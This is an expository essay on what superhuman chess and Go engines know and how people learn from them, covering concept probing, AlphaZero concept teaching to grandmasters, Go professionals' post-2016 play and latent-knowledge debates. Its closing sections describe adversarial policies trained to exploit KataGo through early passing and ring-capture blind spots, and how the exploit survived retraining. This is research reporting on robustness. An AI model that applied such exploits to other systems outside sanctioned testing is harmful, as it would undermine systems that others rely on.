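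Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's preferred moves would achieve, using some of the same Stockfish 8 terms as the AlphaZero study, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the lost puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

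In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move that the policy chose. This is a small, natural case of latent knowledge. It complicates the idea of a direct translator, because a reporter asked for the best move could give one answer from a middle layer or the value output, and another from the final policy. The puzzles have known solutions, so the researchers could tell which answer was right.

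Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in the newer network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By altering individual features, the researchers traced the error to too much weight on defence around the pawn on g2.

Even the place where a network does a calculation can shift without retraining. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled attention heads one at a time in an eight-layer network that imitates human players. When Litman raised the imitated rating from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 of a layer deeper. Findings about where a network computes something may therefore hold only for the conditions under which they were measured.

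### Concepts on a shuffled board

The AlphaZero probes used positions from ordinary human games, where certain arrangements of pieces recur often. A network could do well on these positions by recognising the arrangements. Chess960 offers a way to check this. It shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game, which makes memorised openings useless, but the general principles of play still apply.

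Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Unlike AlphaZero, it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. The researchers chose six strategic concepts from a labelled collection of standard positions, and experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. They then trained probes on standard chess and tested them on both kinds of position. The most accurate of their three methods gave these results:

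| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues put the loss at 10–20% and concluded that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. Their own results show a smaller loss, with accuracy falling by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods, and by 7.6 on average.

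The probes may also be partly at fault. A probe trained on standard positions can learn to rely on things that usually accompany a knight outpost, such as a familiar pawn formation, and then fail on a shuffled board even if the network still represents the outpost. A reporter trained on ordinary games could fail in the same way. Probes trained only on Chess960 should avoid this problem, but with the most accurate method they did better on three concepts and worse on the other three. They also had only 40 positions per concept, which is very few for fitting weights to 1,024 activations.

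Accuracy also fell with depth. It was about 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 and 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, while random guessing would score 50%. The researchers describe the deeper representations as "alien". Some of AlphaZero's concepts also faded with depth. In both cases, the network may simply have stopped using the information or begun to represent it differently.

The network's play is better evidence that it depends on familiar positions. Lomasov and colleagues put its rating at about 2750 in standard chess but closer to an amateur's in Chess960.

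## Teaching AlphaZero's own concepts to four grandmasters

Linear probes like those in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* can find only ideas that people have already named. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's strongest chess players. The researchers call the set of human knowledge H and the set of machine knowledge M. Material and king safety belong to both sets. The ideas they looked for belong to M − H, the set of everything in M that is not in H.

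Treating knowledge as a set of items makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Schut and colleagues accept that almost any complex chess idea will be related to a familiar one, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, and may be new only in the kind of position where it applies. They add that describing a new idea in words makes it look old, because the words come from existing ideas. They therefore define a concept without relying on words, as "a unit of knowledge" that helps someone solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They look inside AlphaZero for a concept vector, a direction in the network's activation space that represents one idea.

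The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. Schut's Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives more detail on the early steps.

### From a search tree to a concept vector

AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of standard openings. The researchers then compared two versions of the program from the end of its training, both better than any human player. They were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 0.61 points per game against the other. The researchers kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves and the choice of move made a meaningful difference to the stronger version's evaluation.

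The reasoning is that whatever separates the two versions must be something AlphaZero learned late, so it is probably complex and may be unknown to people. The last step is a guess, because a program can be slow to learn something that people find easy, as Leela's trouble with zugzwang suggests.

For each position, AlphaZero's tree search supplies a chosen line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers a line for a reason, and that the reason leaves a trace in the activations all along the line. They look for the smallest vector **v** that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones:

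minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the vector of one layer's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, which is *T* moves long. **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ is the corresponding vector at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. The latest branching point, *T̃*, is five moves before the end, so that the two lines have time to diverge. Keeping ‖**v**‖₁ small pushes most entries of **v** to zero, as the similar penalty did for the probes.

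Suppose a layer had only three activations. After every move, the third was higher in the chosen line than in the rejected one, while the first two were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The vector (0, 0, 1) would satisfy every inequality with a single non-zero entry. As written, the formula also allows a vector of all zeros, so a working version has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a minimum difference between the two sides.

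AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

The researchers concentrated on two late layers: layer 19, the last before the policy and value parts separate, and layer 23, in the policy part. Late layers tend to hold more complex concepts and influence the move more directly.

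The method works reasonably well on concepts that people can label. Schut found vectors for themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles sorted by strategic idea, and the inequalities held on 90–92% of positions she had set aside for testing. For the terms in Stockfish's evaluation, the figure was 73–77%. When she shifted AlphaZero's activations towards the vector for a theme, the network solved more of that theme's puzzles. The improvement was larger for vectors that had done better on the test positions.

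New concepts have no such puzzle collection. A single position supplies far fewer inequalities than the 16,384 activations in layer 19, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not AlphaZero had one clear reason for its choice. Most of the evidence that a vector means anything therefore has to come from testing it on other positions.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the approach to eliciting latent knowledge. It compares the paired lines to work by Burns and colleagues, who used contrasting pairs to find directions in a language model that correlate with truth, also without labels. However, AlphaZero's own search determines which line in each pair is the good one, so if AlphaZero is wrong about a position, the vector will represent its mistake.

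### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

The first filter tests whether a concept is useful to another player, an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers search for more positions where the vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes and randomly split them into a training set and a test set.

For each concept, the student is the latest saved copy of the network that agrees with the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It should understand chess but not the concept. Training then reduces this quantity over the training positions:

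loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. By minimizing it, the student learns to give each move the probability that the teacher gives it. The researchers then count how often the two networks prefer the same move on the test positions.

A weak network would probably improve after almost any training from a strong one, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They tested both kinds of student on both kinds of position. In the examples they show, students trained on a concept's prototypes did much better on new prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, the students trained on prototypes reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

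Students taught with a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and they improved more than students taught with random positions. The prototypes may simply be better teaching material, with clearer plans or larger differences between good and bad moves. They would then be useful, but the students' improvement would not show that each set contains one distinct idea.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the researchers attribute to the rule for choosing the student. The high rate would make sense if most vectors described only the position they came from, or something that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already learned. But the student is a neural network with the same design as its teacher, and what it can learn from examples may be quite different from what a person can learn.

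### New to people, or rare in their games

The second filter asks whether a concept belongs to AlphaZero's games more than to human ones. The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's, ran all of them through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, reduced each collection to a list of basic patterns. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of patterns from one list, and again from the other:

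novelty = min_β ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The first term is the smallest error with *k* patterns from human games (**u**ᵢʰ), and the second is the smallest error with *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games (**u**ᵢᵃ). A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first filter, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates.

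The researchers also counted how many independent directions each collection occupies:

| Collection | Raw input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games occupy about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 of its network and 3% more in layer 23, although the board positions are no more varied. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that are missing from human games.

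Another explanation is that the measurement favours AlphaZero. Its network trained only on its own games, so it may make finer distinctions among positions like those. The concept vectors also come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so even a vector for an ordinary idea might be easier to rebuild from more positions of the same sort.

Grandmasters also know many ideas that they seldom play. Textbooks teach mate with bishop and knight, but it almost never occurs in grandmasters' games, and a sample of 17,184 positions might not include it. Players may also know a plan but reject it as too risky, or know it from an opening that has gone out of fashion. The score therefore shows at most that a concept is rare in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Researchers could calibrate the score by finding vectors for well-known but uncommon themes in AlphaZero's games and counting how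 many pass as new.

Schut and colleagues chose the score because they wanted a more objective measure of novelty than an expert's opinion. They acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, and especially hard when a concept comes without a description. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", which is some evidence from outside the network that the concepts are new. But their surprise at a move is weaker evidence of this than if they hadn't known the idea behind it.

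### What the grandmasters did

A review on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The *PNAS* version omits their names to protect their privacy and describes them as holders of current and former world championship titles. Kramnik was an unusual choice because he had already examined AlphaZero's games closely for the earlier probing study.

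Each grandmaster received three or four concepts and went through three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position and described their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random, and gave each grandmaster different concepts to cover more concepts in the study.

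Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They had to work out each concept from four examples mixed in with examples of other concepts. The researchers taught this way because it resembles ordinary chess training and avoids putting AlphaZero's ideas into words, which is a separate problem.

In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages. The 2025 version gives the number of puzzles:

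| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last row differs between versions. The preprint gives 44% for the fourth grandmaster's second score, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. The *PNAS* table itself lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which also fits a denominator of 16.

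### A concept that was learned and one that was not

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, this player made the natural developing move 9.Be3. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which invites Black to attack the bishop with a pawn (9...h6). The bishop then goes to e3 anyway, so White has used an extra move to get the black pawn from h7 to h6.

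The point becomes clear several moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, which exposes the queen to Black's bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures.

White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing pieces, while the pawn on h6 leaves the black king open to attack. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

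In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. The grandmaster explained afterwards that the move protects a pawn on f4, keeps a black knight out of e4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes the b-pawn. In AlphaZero's main line, that push comes five moves later, with 26.b4. It gives away a pawn directly in front of White's king, which most players would avoid, but it opens the position at a bad moment for Black. White then also sacrifices a knight and ends up better.

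The researchers suggest that both puzzles use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces and restrict Black's plans, though they concede that the link may not be obvious. They also graphed how the vector relates to vectors for human concepts, and found links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. Neither link would lead a player to 9.Bg5. Other puzzles for the concept are solved by bishop moves, including 24.Bb3 for White and 22...Bc6 for Black.

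The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In two of the puzzles for this concept, White's correct move is a pawn advance, 33.g4 on the king's side in one and 18.a4 on the queen's side in the other. Such advances typically gain space but leave weaker squares behind, and pawns can't move backward. Every grandmaster knows this trade-off, so the hard part is judging when the space is worth the weaker squares, and four examples may not be enough to learn that. Schut and colleagues mention that some concepts may be harder to teach than others, that puzzles vary in difficulty and that players sometimes overthink.

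An improvement from zero out of four to two out of four is also weak evidence of learning. If a player could solve two of the eight puzzles without teaching, and the puzzles were assigned to the two phases at random, both solvable puzzles would fall in the later phase 21% of the time.

### How uncertain the gain is

Across all four grandmasters, 13 of 52 answers were right before teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. If every answer counts as independent, the gain and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

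0.471 − 0.250 ± 1.96 × √(0.250 × 0.750/52 + 0.471 × 0.529/51) ≈ 0.22 ± 0.18

The data therefore fit a true gain of 4 to 40 percentage points. Answers by the same person are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The result also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, whose score rose from zero to five, while the fourth improved by a single puzzle. Without the first grandmaster, the gain is 16 points, with an interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 38.

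Schut and colleagues did their own test by concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a stated standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small if it measures how much the gains varied from concept to concept. Scores rose by 11 puzzles in total, and the most even way to reach that total is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.3. This puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but far weaker than the seven standard errors implied by the stated figure.

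A cruder test counts only the direction of each change. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the chance that at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would rise is about 5%.

The two versions also differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. According to the preprint's abstract, the work shows that extracting and learning such knowledge is possible. Schut and colleagues' abstract for the *PNAS* paper, on the website of Schut's Oxford group, calls the human study "preliminary", and the paper's discussion of sample size says the results should be seen only as a proof of concept.

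### Other reasons for improving

Even if the gain is real, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the answer is often a quiet or strange-looking move and that the obvious capture is probably wrong. Knowing this would help with any puzzle from the same source.

Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible for games, but these puzzles are unusual because a program selected them, and the players could learn what kind it tends to select. Practice with the format could also account for part of the 22-point gain.

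The human study lacked the control used in the experiment with student networks, where some students studied random positions. The grandmasters might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. It argues that strong players often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations, or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. With the bishop move to g5, for example, provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar plan, but it is hard to see that one pawn's position decides whether a queen sacrifice several moves later wins or loses. On this view, the grandmasters failed because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lacked a concept.

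This explains the low scores before teaching better than the rise afterwards, because the grandmasters can't have become much better at calculating in between. But they may have learned which lines to calculate. Schut and colleagues would probably count that as knowledge, since they think AlphaZero differs from people largely in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. They mention that it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

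### What a better test would need

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the study had no independent standard for which moves were right. The preprint describes checks on the puzzles, but these relied on AlphaZero playing against itself. It also mentions flawed puzzles in which the position was a draw, where more than one move may be good enough. This scoring would give a grandmaster no credit for finding an equally good alternative, but would reward learning to imitate AlphaZero's preferences even where they made no difference.

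Researchers could fix part of this with a strong independent engine, such as a recent version of Stockfish. They could use it to estimate how much worse each grandmaster's move was than the best one, and to find and remove puzzles with several good answers. Its estimates might be wrong, but they would not depend on AlphaZero's training.

Researchers could find out whether the concepts themselves matter by teaching each player half of them and testing the player on all of them. Improvement on the untaught half would measure the general effect of seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and any further improvement on the taught half would be specific to the concepts taught.

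Such a trial would need many more answers. Suppose half of the 22-point gain came from general practice, so players would solve 36% of the untaught puzzles and 47% of the taught ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 310 answers to each kind of puzzle. If each player attempted twelve of each kind, that would take about 26 grandmasters, and perhaps more if some concepts are much harder than others.

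Schut and colleagues agree that statistical conclusions need a larger study. They also suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why their first choice fails. They note that their method looks for only one concept behind each plan, and only for concepts that a single direction can represent.

No one seems to have published a reanalysis of the puzzles with a modern engine, although the researchers have released the positions. Outsiders can check AlphaZero's solutions, but they can't regrade the grandmasters' individual answers, which remain private. They also can't repeat the search for concepts in AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary. Leela Chess Zero, which is open source, would be the natural engine to try instead.

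## Go engines: what professionals learned and where the engines were wrong

The AlphaZero study tried to teach four grandmasters. In Go, the whole profession has trained with superhuman engines since 2017, and records of professional games go back decades, so researchers can compare play before and after the engines arrived. They have also found a kind of position that the engines misjudge with high confidence, although beginners can judge it correctly.

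Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it, and a group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to a participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the professional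 commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his display board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. That estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Silver calls the move brilliant and says it created a pattern in the centre that won the game.

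Later engines support a more modest view of move 37. Professionals were wrong to rule it out, but AlphaGo would have lost little by playing something else. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, writes in *what was so great about move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, but that the engine's evaluation barely changes over this move and the next few, and that both players had other options about as good.

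The 25% also suggests that the knowledge is in the trained network rather than in the search. Wu sees no critical tactics around the move for a search to solve. The possible continuations are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. He thinks a network learns to judge this from a huge number of games, and doubts that anyone could give an explanation in words that was more than "curiosity-stopping".

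### Measuring seventy years of decisions

One famous move says little about whether people learned anything. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two:

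decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who always matched KataGo would score 100. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

A game counted as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that no previous game in the collection contained. Novelty had been slowly falling as the collection grew, because more sequences had already been played, but it jumped after 2016.

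Shin and colleagues related the two measures with a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game. Before superhuman engines, the move that first departed from known games was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these first new moves were 1.11 points better than before and other moves were 0.60 points better, so the gap shrank to 0.09 points, with new moves still slightly worse. The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, but the researchers leave it to future research to establish this.

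*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used the engine Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. The public first got an engine stronger than any professional in February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, adopted methods like AlphaGo's. Before that release, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so if the losses added up, this would save each player about 11 percentage points of winning chance per game.

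Several findings suggest that the engines caused the improvement. Professionals are not allowed to use engines during a match, yet their moves matched the engine's first choice more often after the release. Players under 27, who probably took up the engines more readily, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional strength, had no such effect, so having a computer to practise against was not enough.

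Both studies use an engine as the standard for judging moves. This is hard to avoid because every win between professionals is also a loss for one of them, so their results can't show whether the whole profession has improved. But the engines that scored the moves learned in much the same way as those the players studied, so a player who copied an engine's mistake could be scored as having improved.

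Matches against engines provide a different kind of evidence. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about a 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points, and won two of the three games, the last by 11.5 points. Morse says that another engine, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. However, the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play aggressively in handicap games, so the result gives only a rough idea of the current gap between engines and top professionals. It also can't show how far that gap has closed, because no leading player had played such a match before 2016.

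### Understanding or memory

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved just by memorising the engines' openings. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21. It rose even for a player's reply straight after the opponent had left the engine's preferred line.

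They also checked whether the new ideas were the players' own. They generated 600,000 moves by having an engine play itself, then added them to the collection as if they had been played just before 2016. If players were copying sequences like these, their games should then have looked much less novel, but the results hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only recited whole sequences, but they don't rule out that players memorised smaller patterns. A new board position can still contain a corner that both players have memorised. A player may also have learned an engine's second choice, or a move that a different engine prefers, and neither would count as a match with KataGo.

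Corner patterns, known as joseki, do show a great deal of copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner and traced 80,952 of them through professional games from 2003 to 2021 (*The dual edges of AI*, 2025). The pattern that became the most popular had almost never occurred before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most common patterns together made up 8–13% of the total for years, then rose to as much as 37%.

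The researchers also added up the squares of all the shares:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

If *n* patterns were equally common, *H* would be 1/*n*. *H* rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from using 200 equally common patterns to using 20. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can combine a few popular corner patterns into new board positions.

The strongest players changed their play most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals began, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth began. Choi and colleagues reason that because an engine doesn't explain its moves, only a very good player can work out what they are for. However, their study of move quality found that weaker professionals improved more. Both findings may be true, since the best players had less room to improve.

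In Shin Jinseo's second game against KataGo, the engine went into one of the most complicated joseki. Morse says Shin Jinseo played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. But Morse thinks professionals learned a more general lesson from the engines, which is that a player can leave any pattern halfway through if another part of the board matters more, and can mix several patterns so that the opponent's standard replies no longer fit together.

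Wu thinks new openings matter less than people suppose, because a small early advantage is easily lost in the rest of a human game. He thinks the main benefit of the engines is probably fast and reliable feedback on mistakes. Such feedback could improve a player's judgement in unfamiliar positions without giving the player reasons they could put into words. People still have to interpret the feedback themselves, although *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that some language models can now comment on Go moves, sometimes misusing the terms.

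*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that professionals' style of play has changed as well. It measures how much is unresolved in a position by placing a stone on a random empty point and recording how this shifts KataGo's prediction of who will own each area at the end of the game. Many such trials produce a table of links showing which groups and contested areas depend on each other. The position's "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of this table, which grows when many parts of the board are linked at once. If every link had a strength of 1, two separate pairs of groups would give a tension of 1, and four groups that all depended on one another would give 3.

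Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026 and peaked from 2016 to 2019. The rise began in 2008, when programs were still far weaker than professionals, so superhuman engines can't explain all of it. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games because beginners leave many weak groups on the board, so higher tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Cerioli and colleagues found that modern professionals' games resemble those of engines, with dependencies across the whole board. Professionals still make errors at a higher rate as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low.

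### Knowing everything the engine knows

Professionals have learned some of what the engines know. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to learn everything the best available engine knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could say, without running the engine, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves on the other side of the board. They could also write a new program that played just like it without copying its parameters. Filan thought this would be good practice for understanding more powerful systems, partly because people would have to decide what it means for a model to know something.

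Much of the dispute that followed was about that meaning. On the strictest reading, one person would have to hold all of the engine's knowledge in their head and so play about as well as it does. Some participants thought this was practically impossible. Others wondered whether a year's course for professionals could cover the important part, with principles replacing the details.

One objection was that there may be no principles to extract. An engine's judgement might amount to something like this:

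value = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀₀₀*f*₂₀₀₀₀

Each *f* is a feature of the board, and each *w* is a weight that happens to help predict who wins. These 20,000 weights may have no shorter description. A person could fully understand the formula and still be unable to use it during a game, just as someone can understand how a program builds an endgame table without knowing what the table contains.

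Paul Christiano suggested a "lazy" version of the goal, in which a system could answer any question about what the engine knows, so nobody would have to hold all the knowledge at once. An endgame table would then be an easy case, because it can already answer the question of whether White wins a given position. The report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano co-wrote later that year, uses the term "reporter" for this kind of system.

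Another participant doubted that "know" applies to a network at all, since a game used in training may leave nothing in the network but a 1% change in the strength of one connection. Someone else proposed avoiding the word by testing how well the engine's moves can be predicted. The error would be measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happens, so zero would mean perfect prediction. But a second copy of the engine would pass this test without any person learning anything, so the rules would have to ban copies, and it is hard to say which other programs count as copies.

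Christiano's version seems the most useful because it accepts that the knowledge may be too large for one mind but still gives people access to any part of it. However, it doesn't settle whether the answers are true. Filan said that by knowledge he meant something closer to belief, which can be false. Another participant was fairly confident that the best engines knew whether a move kills a group. They usually do in ordinary games, but researchers soon found large groups that the engines misjudged completely.

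### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its design was much like AlphaZero's, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own side's moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. The program could see the network's output for any position but had no access to its weights.

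The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were settled. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo's territory didn't count while those stones remained. The researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, then trained a second attacker.

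The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, usually around a smaller group of the attacker's own. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the stones but doesn't take them. These were the results against KataGo without the passing fix:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
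| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching further helps, but not enough, and ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

For most of a typical game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99%, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 189, with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points. In another game, its estimate rose and fell several times and was 91% at move 248, 25 moves before the capture.

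The attacker is otherwise a very weak player. *Human games*, on the same website, records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent such a circle. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo by the Elo formula, making it by far the strongest player in the world.

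### Kellin Pelrine wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat the same bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

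Without further training, the computer attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won six of nine against the same engine at 4,096 simulations per move. He had understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to a different opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several more engines.

This is also an unusually clear case of a person learning from a machine. Pelrine had only the attacker's games to study, much as the grandmasters had only AlphaZero's moves. From those games he learned an idea that he could put into words and teach, and his wins confirmed it without relying on any engine's evaluation. The idea was probably easier to learn than AlphaZero's concepts because it is simple and has a large, visible effect.

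### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Wu had trained a version of KataGo in a similar way for a famous Go problem, starting games from positions in the problem without giving the network the human solution. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, which describes that work, lists unusual shapes among the blind spots of modern engines.

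The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against a May 2023 version running 4,096 simulations.

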